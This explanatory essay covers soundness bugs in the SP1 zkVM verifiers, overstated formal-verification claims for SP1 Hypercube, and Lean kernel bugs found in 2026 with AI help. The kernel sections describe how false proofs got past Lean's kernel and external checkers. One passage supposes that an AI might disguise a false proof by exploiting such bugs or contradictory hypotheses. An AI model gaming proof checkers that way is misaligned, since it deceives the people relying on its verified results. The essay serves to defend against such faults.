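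The same update fixed two other soundness errors. In one, the prover supplied a list matching claimed values to parts of the circuit, and the native verifier used the list without checking it. The recursive verifier was safe because Succinct had built its circuits in advance from correct lists. The other error was in Plonky3, a library that SP1 depends on, which combined many claimed values with a number from the hash without first putting the values into the hash. SP1's native verifier called this library, and Succinct had copied the library's logic into the recursive verifier, so both had the fault. A test that compared the two verifiers could have found the first error but not the second.

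GitLab's *SP1 has missing verifier checks and fiat-shamir observations* (2025) notes that two audits had covered the code with the unchecked list, and that the audit of version 3 had covered the code with the unchecked flag.

### The argument over disclosure

Succinct's advisory is dated 15 January 2025. The company also alerted all its known customers, posted a notice in its Telegram group, and froze the contracts that passed proofs to the old verifiers on public blockchains. According to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*, a LambdaClass developer known as Fede said his team went public because Succinct's communication lacked urgency.

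Succinct replied that other good teams had followed "the exact same procedure". Nockchain's *Succinct vs Fede*, a secondhand account of the dispute, reports that Fede called this "delusional" and cited Zcash as the proper standard. If he meant Zcash's 2018 flaw, the comparison is odd, because Zcash's developers published their account more than three months after fixing it.

Much of the disagreement was about who could be at risk. Succinct ran its own proving network and controlled access to it, so customers who accepted proofs only from that network were at little risk from an outsider with an altered prover. Avail, a blockchain project in this position, said it had not been exposed. But SP1 is open source, so anyone could run a prover or build a service that accepted proofs from the public, and Succinct couldn't privately warn users it didn't know about. For this reason, Anurag Arjun of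 Avail wanted better public disclosure, though he thought Succinct had handled the repair responsibly. Succinct's defenders pointed out that early publicity can help attackers, which is a good argument for silence before a repair exists but a weaker one afterwards. According to Nockchain, Succinct published a full explanation on 27 January.

The same three groups had earlier shown, in LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs*, that a program running on SP1 could overwrite the register that should always hold 0, and so "prove" that 42 is prime. Succinct replied that a proof about a malicious program is meaningless. It later added constraints that prevent the overwriting, but maintained that SP1 had always complied with the RISC-V specification.

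LambdaClass blames large, complicated codebases and commercial pressure to release them early. It offers no measurements, but the unchecked flag fits the first explanation. SP1 already had a function for the check, but some parts of the recursive verifier didn't call it.

### CVE-2026-40323

A contest on a development version of SP1 in September and October 2025 revealed another gap, this time in the last step of verification. SP1 keeps a list of approved verification keys for its recursion circuits, so that a prover can't substitute a circuit with some checks removed. The final proof includes a fingerprint of this list. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) says that two verification functions read the fingerprint but never compared it with the trusted one, so a prover could have used its own list. The contest's judges rated the gap as medium severity, although the report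 says it could have let a prover certify invalid runs.

In April 2026 Succinct disclosed a flaw in the recursive verifier of SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 (CVE-2026-40323). SP1 records a program's run in tables. The verifier hashes each table's row count into the commitment, and also uses the row counts to locate each table's data when it evaluates the polynomials. The native verifier takes the row counts for both steps from the same data, so they always agree. The recursive circuit took them from two separate parts of the witness, and OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) explains that no constraint required them to match.

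For example, if two tables have one column each, with 3 and 5 rows, the running totals used in the evaluation should be 3 and 8. A dishonest prover could have committed to 3 and 5 rows but supplied the totals 4 and 8, which describe two tables of 4 rows. The circuit checked the totals and the overall size only against other numbers used in the evaluation, so these checks could not detect a mismatch with the commitment.

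Some of SP1's tables describe the circuit, including which constraints apply where, so a prover might have misrepresented the rules as well as the data. Nobody has demonstrated a complete forgery, because changing the layout of one table also restricts the tables related to it. OSV warns against relying on this unintended obstacle and rates the flaw 8.9 out of 10.

A participant in Succinct's bug bounty programme on Code4rena found the flaw. Version 6.1.0 recalculates the running totals from the committed row counts and requires them to equal the totals used in the evaluation. In the example, it would compare 3 with 4 and reject the proof. Version 5 never had the flaw.

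## Valid proofs that covered less than announced: SP1 Hypercube and lean-zip

The row-count flaw was in SP1 Hypercube, which Succinct had announced as formally verified six months earlier. The proofs, written in Lean, didn't rule out the flaw because they covered only the constraints for the processor's instructions, and Succinct had said that it was assuming the underlying proof system was correct. When the Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean code in May 2026, it found that the theorems also fell short for 11 of the 62 instructions that Succinct had claimed to have verified. Lean had checked the proofs correctly, but they established less than readers of the announcement would have expected.

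### Statements, hypotheses and axioms

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, and the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this limit with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

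Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If the author had written "for every n that is at least 3 and less than 3", the proof would take one line and Lean would accept it.

Conditions like "n is at least 3" are *hypotheses*, and a theorem doesn't cover cases that don't meet them. A theorem may also depend on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. If an axiom is false, every theorem that relies on it is in doubt.

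Reading a theorem's statement can be a lot of work. Axiom Math's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. According to Xena, the system's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

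Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the headline. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results that October, and Xena counts about 38 cases in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems.

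### The announcement about 62 instructions

On 9 October 2025, Succinct announced in *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified "the entire core" of the zkVM against the official RISC-V specification. The announcement listed 62 instructions: 41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 for control flow (such as jumps), and 11 for reading and writing memory.

SP1 divides its circuit into *chips*, each responsible for one instruction or a few similar ones. A chip has a table, and each row of the table records one executed instruction. A row has 34 entries for addition and 247 for division. In words, the theorem for addition is:

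> If a row satisfies the chip's constraints, is not padding, and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then SP1 and the official specification give the same state afterwards.

This is a soundness theorem for a single step. It covers every row that satisfies the constraints, including rows that a dishonest prover made up. Such a theorem would be false for the weakened zero test, because the row in = 3, inv = 0, out = 1 satisfies the test's only constraint but has the wrong output.

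Succinct disclosed many of the limits. It assumed that Lean's kernel, the proof system and the *lookup bus*, which links the chips' tables, were correct. It also assumed that software had accurately translated SP1's constraints and the RISC-V specification into Lean. It had not yet proved anything about memory consistency, the property that a program reads back what it last wrote. So even 62 perfect theorems would have covered individual instructions rather than the run of a whole program.

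The Lean code also contains four axioms, which Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, the Ethereum Foundation's review, goes through one by one. One of them concerns an optional memory-protection feature. Each row has an entry called real, which is 1 for an executed instruction, and an entry called trusted, which is 1 if SP1 looks the instruction up in the program. A constraint connects them:

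> (real − trusted) · (flag − 1) = 0

If the feature is off, `flag` is 0 and the second factor is −1, so `trusted` must equal `real` and SP1 looks up every executed instruction. If the feature is on, the second factor is 0 and `trusted` can have any value. The axiom sets `flag` to 0, so the theorems don't apply to programs that use the feature.

Two other axioms state that a memory check in the RISC-V specification always succeeds. Gunton considers this true for SP1. The developers made it an axiom because the check contains a loop too long for Lean to work through.

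### Eleven instructions without a complete proof

Gunton found complete and correct theorems for 51 of the 62 instructions: 40 of the 41 for arithmetic and logic, 7 of the 10 for control flow, and 4 of the 11 for memory. The other 11 had several different problems:

| Instructions | What they do | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLTI | Checks whether a register is less than a constant | The hypotheses contradict each other |
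| JALR | Jumps to an address calculated from a register | A hypothesis excludes valid inputs |
| LUI, AUIPC | Build large constants and addresses | No theorem |
| LD | Loads eight bytes from memory | No theorem |
| LB, LBU | Load one byte | Unfinished proof |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Load two or four bytes | Unfinished proof of a theorem about loading one byte |

Nethermind had worked only on the arithmetic and logic instructions, so ten of the eleven were in Succinct's share.

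For LUI, AUIPC and LD, the developers had brought the constraints into Lean but never stated a soundness theorem. Lean can't report a theorem as missing because it has no list of the theorems a project should contain.

The six unfinished proofs contained the word *sorry*, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Programmers use it to leave one part of a proof for later while they work on another. Lean prints a warning and can list everything unproved that a theorem depends on, so these gaps were easy to find, but the announcement didn't mention them.

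Four of the six theorems also had the wrong specification. LH loads two bytes and LW loads four, but the developers had set the width to one byte in both files. If two neighbouring bytes in memory are 5 and 1, LH should return 5 + 256 · 1 = 261, but its theorem compares SP1 with an instruction that loads only the first byte and returns 5.

Gunton warns that these proofs would establish the wrong thing even if someone completed them, but they may be impossible to complete. If SP1 loads two bytes correctly, it returns 261, and the theorem as stated looks false. Someone who tried to replace the *sorry* with a real proof would probably have got stuck and discovered the wrong width. The placeholder removed the main safeguard against a wrong specification, which is that a false statement can't be proved.

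SLTI had no such safeguard, because its theorem was *vacuous*, meaning that no case could satisfy its hypotheses. The comparison chip handles several instructions, and one entry in each row identifies which. One hypothesis required this entry to be 1, and another, left over from copying the code for a related instruction, required it to be 0. The proof was complete and contained no *sorry*, but because anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would have accepted any other conclusion too, even that SLTI always returns 7.

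The contradiction was also hard to see in the code. The developers had declared the leftover hypothesis 50 lines above the correct one, and Lean added it to the theorem automatically. Someone reading the theorem in the file would have seen only the correct hypothesis.

Once someone corrected the copying error, the intended theorem was easy to prove. The chip had always handled SLTI correctly, and no attack had been possible. But if a later change to SP1 had broken SLTI before the correction, the miscopied theorem would still have passed.

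### JALR, the instruction with a real bug

JALR adds a constant to the number in a register and jumps to the resulting address. Under the RISC-V specification, the processor sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0 before jumping, so 1,005 becomes 1,004, which is a multiple of 4. SP1 skipped this step and required the original sum to be a multiple of 4, so a valid program that jumped this way made the prover crash. If the prover had continued, the verifier would have rejected its proof.

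This was a completeness bug, and it did not let anyone get a false claim accepted. The practical danger was that someone could deliberately submit a program SP1 couldn't prove. Gunton expects the effect was limited, because compilers almost never produce such jumps. Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0, which also closed the row-count gap.

The Lean theorem for JALR applies only when the sum, before any change to its last digit, is a multiple of 4. With a sum of 1,004, SP1 and the specification agree. The theorem doesn't cover a sum of 1,005, which is an example of the one kind of case in which SP1 went wrong.

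Removing the hypothesis would not have exposed the bug. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 has constraints that imply the hypothesis, and version 6.0.2 does check that the sum is a multiple of 4. With that check, no accepted row can contain 1,005, so a soundness theorem without the hypothesis would also have been true, and only a completeness theorem would have failed.

The developers wrote in the README of the original *SP1 Lean* repository that they had proved both properties for each instruction. Gunton found that they had proved only soundness, and therefore calls the announcement's word "correctness" inaccurate. If the project is judged on soundness alone, the bug was outside its scope. Gunton still leaves JALR out of the 51 because the hypothesis excludes inputs that the specification allows. Someone who cared only about false passes might count JALR as covered.

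### How the gaps came to light

An ordinary test revealed the JALR bug. The organisation behind RISC-V maintains a standard set of test programs, with expected results computed from the official specification. SP1 version 6.0.2 passed 62 of the 64 that applied to it. (The match with the 62 instructions is a coincidence.) SP1 failed the tests for JALR and for FENCE, an instruction that it had never implemented and Succinct had not claimed.

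The comparison with an outside reference was essential because SP1's constraints, the code that fills in the table, and the code that runs programs on ordinary processors all left out the same step. Tests of these three against each other would have shown no disagreement.

Alex Hicks then looked for similar problems in the other theorems. He gave an AI agent the JALR case as an example and had it list every theorem with its hypotheses and judge whether the hypotheses were reasonable under the RISC-V specification. This uncovered the vacuous SLTI theorem and the wrong widths. Gunton believes that people reading the lists of hypotheses would have missed both.

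By then Succinct had repeated its claim in stronger terms. When it opened Hypercube for general use on 19 February 2026, its launch post, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, advertised "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and left out the assumptions. Anyone could have checked the claim, because the Lean code had been public since the day of the first announcement. Gunton credits the first announcement with stating its assumptions but still finds "significant misleading statements" in it. He attributes them partly to simplification for a general audience and partly to real errors in the proofs.

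It was also unclear which circuit the theorems described. The repository recorded the versions of Lean and its mathematics library, but not the version of SP1 from which the developers had extracted the constraints.

### Succinct's newer proofs

Succinct has since rebuilt the proofs. In the newer *SP1 Lean*, every chip has a soundness proof that contains no *sorry* and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The developers also prove that the constraints in their theorems are identical to a copy extracted automatically from SP1's Rust code. zkSecurity's proof for Orchard had no such mechanical link, although SP1's link still requires trusting the extraction program.

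The new version uses Clean, the framework zkSecurity also used to formalise Orchard. zkSecurity demonstrates Clean with the zero test, which needs separate proofs of soundness and completeness. A developer who supplied only the soundness proof would leave a visible gap.

The README lists five completeness proofs that are still unfinished. Four are for the chips that handle multiplication, division and the two kinds of shift, and the fifth is for a step in a result about the whole machine. The developers emphasise that these gaps can't weaken a soundness claim, and they state that they don't yet have an end-to-end proof of the zkVM. A README with this much detail in October 2025 would have prevented much of the confusion.

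### lean-zip: a proved program on an unproved foundation

The SP1 theorems are about a circuit, and people can use SP1 without running the Lean code. Users of lean-zip, a data-compression library written in Lean, do run the Lean code. They therefore also rely on Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that manages memory for a running Lean program and is written largely in C and C++.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, announced the project in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His colleague Kim Morrison had used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove the result correct. The work took about two months and 660 sessions with the AI, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem is that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than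 one gigabyte returns exactly the original.

De Moura regards the size limit as a by-product of how the AI built the proof. In June 2026, the nonprofit that develops Lean presented a newer version of the theorem that lets the user choose the limit.

The theorem would also be true of a program that left data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, so other proofs and tests have to establish that lean-zip uses the zlib format. It also covers only the decompression of files that lean-zip itself has compressed, and attackers send files that no correct compressor would produce.

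The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with such files. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not assume the code was flawless, then left the agent to run fuzzers over a weekend. After more than 105 million runs, it had found two bugs.

The more serious bug was in the runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which returns to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a program asked for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, which overwrote whatever was stored next to them. Attackers can often use such errors to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug until the developers fixed it in version 4.29.1, released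 on 14 April 2026. They also added checks so that similar mistakes elsewhere would stop the program instead of corrupting memory.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip program checks the figure first. lean-zip had no theorems about this part of its code.

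Neither bug contradicts the main theorem. The blog post goes too far in stating that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime. The theorem about compression is a piece of mathematics and remained true. The assumption enters when someone runs the program, because the arrays in the theorem are mathematical objects and the arrays in the computer need real memory. (A bug in the kernel would be a different matter.)

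The post's title nevertheless started an argument. John Regehr (2026), who had fuzzed the verified compiler CompCert about 15 years earlier, praised the post as an example of finding real problems in formally verified code. Georg Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in unverified code, and pointed out that the post reports no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The post also compares the result with CompCert, where fuzzing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

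Weissenbacher is right about where the bugs were, but the clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it. Testing the theorem would have required looking for data that changed after being compressed and decompressed, and the post describes no such search.

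CE Labs had given the same reply about its own verified code two months earlier. In February 2026 the company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that CE Labs answered that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". To judge whether a library is safe to install, a customer needs to know which parts the proofs cover, which neither "verified" nor "we found bugs" specifies.

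## Proof assistants that accepted false theorems: Rocq and Lean in 2026

The bugs in lean-zip and CE Labs' libraries left the theorems about that software true. A fault in a proof assistant's kernel does more damage, because theorems the kernel has accepted may be false. The kernel of Rocq, a leading proof assistant called Coq until 2025, has had several such faults, and in 2026 people working with AI models found more in Lean's kernel. Lean's kernel and a second checker by a different author both accepted one false proof.

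### A small kernel in a large program

Users find proofs with *tactics*, programs that fill in the steps of an argument. The tactics produce a complete record of the proof in a simple formal language, and the kernel checks only this record. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes the kernel as having only the machinery Lean's logic requires.

In Lean and Rocq, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. Just as 5 has the type "natural number", a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 has the type "2 + 2 = 4". The kernel checks a proof by working out the type of each expression in it and comparing that with the expected type. If it skips an expression, it may accept an unproved statement.

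A correct kernel does not guarantee that Rocq will reject every unsound proof. A reply to the Rocq forum question *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that tactics can safely contain bugs as long as they don't corrupt the program's memory. But users can corrupt Rocq's memory, and the person replying was not sure how to prevent this.

Because the record of the proof is ordinary data, a program by another author can check it again. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, calls this a "clean second opinion". Lean has several of these external checkers, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that lean4lean can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Mathlib contains nearly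 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

Isabelle, another proof assistant, follows an older design that needs no such record. Programs can obtain a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions, which carry out the rules of inference. The course text warns that neither design is automatically sound, since the trusted part of either can contain a mistake.

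### What a proof of False does

Lean and Rocq both have a statement called False, which should have no proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of it, every other statement becomes provable.

Anyone who can prove both a statement P and its opposite can prove any statement Q. Since P holds, "P or Q" holds as well. But the opposite of P also holds, which rules out P and leaves Q. The argument is even shorter in Lean. To draw a conclusion from a proof of False, a user must supply an argument for each way in which False could have been proved. There are no such ways, so the conclusion follows without any further argument.

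A short proof of False is the usual way to demonstrate a serious kernel bug, because any statement can be proved from False. A bug in an obscure part of the logic that no mathematician would ever use is therefore enough to "prove" a famous conjecture about whole numbers.

### Programs that run during the check

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean reads the file and build definitions and proofs. Tactics are metaprograms, and hardly anyone could write long proofs without them. Compiling someone's proof therefore also runs their code. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author opened it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file.

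A metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so it may be able to interfere with the kernel's memory. It can also pass a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the *front end*, the part of Lean that translates what users type and catches many errors.

For proofs from a possibly dishonest source, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The person who wants the theorem prepares a *challenge*, a file that states the theorem and has the placeholder *sorry* in place of a proof. Comparator confirms that the submitted solution proves exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms. It then has the kernel check an export of the proof, which is plain data and can't run code. Users can add external checkers to this last step.

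Comparing the statements is necessary because Lean's syntax is so flexible. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Each precaution covers a different way of cheating:

| Way of cheating | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| A missing proof or an invented axiom | The list of axioms behind the theorem |
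| An altered statement or definition | Comparison with the challenge |
| A metaprogram that interferes with the kernel | Checking the export in a separate process |
| A proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel and survives export | An external checker that rejects the same proof |

The bugs of summer 2026 tested the last two rows.

### Why AI made kernel bugs more dangerous

Mathematicians had long known that kernels contain bugs. Rocq's developers keep an official list of critical bugs, graded partly by whether someone could trigger them by accident. Several concern the check that a recursive definition terminates. Without this check, a user could define a function by f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtract f(n) from both sides and conclude that 0 = 1.

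Grading bugs by accident made sense when people wrote the proofs. The authors of a verified compiler, for example, have no wish to fool themselves, and they are very unlikely to stumble on a bug in just the way needed to hide a real mistake. AI models changed this in two ways, by making bugs easier to find and by writing proofs that nobody reads. In December 2025, on Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) warned that an AI might make a false proof look believable by exploiting Lean's quirks. The trick could be as sophisticated as a real soundness bug or as simple as contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. (Succinct's theorem about the SLTI instruction contained a contradiction of this second kind, though by accident.)

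Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few soundness bugs had turned up in Lean over the years. In 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, there was a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, the external checkers and other proof assistants.

An external checker can therefore be wrong too. It is still useful even if it is no more reliable than the kernel, as long as the two make different mistakes.

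Leonardo de Moura argued in a blog post of 16 March, *Who Watches the Provers?*, that a false proof would have to get past every kernel at once. Four months later, two kernels accepted the same false proof.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The first bug fixed that summer gave little cause for alarm. Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious metaprogram could prove False because the kernel failed to reject certain definitions containing *free variables*, symbols like the x in "let x be a number", which mean something only within one argument. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was unaffected.

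On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception. Kumar's proof contained no *sorry*, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

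The proof was worthless as mathematics. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. (The flaw also has an entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2026-72844, which Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) reproduces with a publication date of 20 August.)

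The bug was in the kernel's handling of *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the type being defined, "tree", appears inside another type, "list of trees". Before checking the definition, the kernel removes the nesting by replacing "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates.

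Some types have *phantom* parameters, which are part of the type's name but are not used to build its members. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), these parameters disappeared when the kernel generated the auxiliary type. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type before accepting the original, so it never checked the expressions supplied for those parameters.

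Lean's front end checks these expressions, so nobody could have made the mistake in ordinary use. A faulty expression could reach the kernel only through a metaprogram. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the kernel's code and not in Lean's logic. A 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, cited by Hales, gives some independent reassurance about the logic. It shows that set theory and a close relative of Lean's type theory can each be translated into the other, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. The result does not cover the kernel's code.

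### How the proof got past nanoda

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. It accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug of its own.

That bug concerned *projections*, expressions that take one component out of a larger object, such as the first number of a pair. A projection names the type of object it applies to, and nanoda did not check that the name was correct. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's repository used a version from before the fix. The proof used an expression that the old nanoda accepted and put it where Lean's kernel did not check it.

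It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two bugs. According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced within days of each other because models capable of finding them had just become available.

The latest version of nanoda had neither bug, so anyone using it would have been safe. Lean4lean had the same mistake as the official kernel, because Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the kernel's, and its users would not have been protected. Carneiro was also working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but it didn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that completing this part would have exposed the bug.

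### Which bugs comparator stopped

Comparator blocked Hulin's bug but not the Collatz bug, which "can be exploited even when using comparator", according to the July release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). Exporting a proof removes the metaprogram that created it, but the faulty definition was part of the proof, so it remained in the export. Comparator then passed it to a kernel that lacked the same check.

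Further searching turned up more bugs. The notes by Lean (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Six of them fix actual or possible soundness bugs, including the two from July:

| What was wrong | Soundness bug? | Could it get past comparator? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free variables in certain definitions (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) | Yes | Yes |
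| Other missing checks for free variables | Possibly | No |
| A fault in the system that divides code into modules | Yes | No |
| Failure to recognise some expressions that may denote statements | Yes | Yes |
| User-chosen names that clash with the kernel's own names for auxiliary types | Yes | No |

The fifth bug matters because Lean has special rules for statements. For example, it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Applying that rule to numbers would make 0 equal to 1, so a kernel must reliably determine whether a type is a statement.

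Comparator therefore stopped four of the six bugs, but the other two could get through. For those two, the notes recommend also running an external checker such as nanoda.

Most of the remaining changes add checks without fixing a known soundness bug. De Moura published another postmortem on 24 August, about a wider search for kernel bugs. In October, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels.

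### One proof against two kernels

De Moura argued in March that a false proof would have to defeat both kernels. This was still literally true after the Collatz case, where the false proof defeated both. He concludes in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

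Using two checkers protects much less against someone who is looking for bugs than against accidents. Suppose each checker misses one in a thousand accidental errors. If their faults are unrelated, both miss the same error only one time in a million. These odds don't apply to an attacker, who can look for a bug in each checker separately. If finding a usable bug takes a week per checker, the attacker has both after two weeks and then only has to exploit them in the same proof.

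A proof that fools two checkers can be hard to build, because each checker may reject the part that fools the other. The Collatz bug made it easy because Lean's kernel ignored one expression completely, so the author could fill it with whatever the other checker would accept. According to the release notes for 4.32.2, the combination was possible because of "the nature of this bug" and could work with other bugs in external checkers too.

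Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared Lean's stored proofs to a spare car, carried on a trailer, that also fails to start when the first car breaks down. In his view, the design had even helped cause the failure, because systems that store proofs tend to put complicated features into the kernel. He contrasted this with the older practice of assuming as little as possible and deriving the rest.

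The Collatz bug supports part of Paulson's argument. Nested inductive types are a complicated feature of Lean's kernel, and Breitner agrees that their code involves "hairy bookkeeping" where mistakes are more likely. But Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. A second checker would also have worked in this case if it had been up to date, since the repaired nanoda was available before Kumar published anything. Still, there is no documented case of someone finding a soundness bug by routinely running a second checker. The July bug was found by a person who examined a sensational result in detail.

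The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to machine-checked mathematics altogether. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", because large bodies of mathematics now depend on one kernel to check their proofs. If a false lemma enters a shared library, anyone who builds on it can prove anything, and people are less likely to notice the lemma as AI systems add millions of lines that nobody reads.

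They cite the Collatz case as evidence and blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's account contradicts this, because nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel did not. The description would fit lean4lean, which did inherit the bug. The difference matters when choosing a second checker, because one that copies the first checker's design may add little protection in the parts that are hard to get right.

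DeMillo and Lipton's wider warning is reasonable for bugs that nobody has found. Once someone finds a bug, though, Lean is in a far better position than Zcash, whose software must still accept proofs from before the Orchard repair. Lean users keep their proofs and can check them again with a corrected kernel. A false lemma would then fail, along with the theorems that depend on it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche, one of the new checkers, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. DeMillo and Lipton also quote a promise on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which is hard to defend after July 2026.

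Nobody has yet reported an AI that cheated in this way on its own. By December, Breitner had not seen a model try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, though he had seen publicity stunts staged to look like unprompted attempts.

### A contradiction from a string function

In September 2026 another false proof circulated, this time a short one of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security firm Trail of Bits had found the flaw with GPT-5.6 while trying out a new method of code review (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's editor showed blue tick marks next to the proof, but the firm said the flaw was not a kernel bug.

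Lean's kernel can compute a result step by step from the definitions, which is slow, or Lean can compile the definitions and run them as an ordinary program. A feature called `native_decide` lets a proof use the compiled program's answer. The two methods should always agree, but they disagreed about a function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof that used both answers could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything.

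Lean records each use of `native_decide` as an additional axiom, and the kernel accepts axioms without proof, so it never confirmed the compiled answer. The list of axioms behind the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem therefore had an extra entry, which anyone could see by printing the list. The tick marks showed only that the theorem followed from the axioms on that list.

The runtime bug found during the lean-zip test could not cause Lean to accept a false theorem. But proofs that use `native_decide` depend partly on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler and runtime to the trusted computing base. A fault in either can then cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

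Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of Lean, compared with about 2.5 million in Mathlib. Lean's community certified the proof as correct within a day, which was too little time for anyone to read it.

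The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases this verdict on four criteria that Xena had published nine days earlier. The statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained it and its maintainers had checked it. It takes one line. If the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement sets that point aside.)

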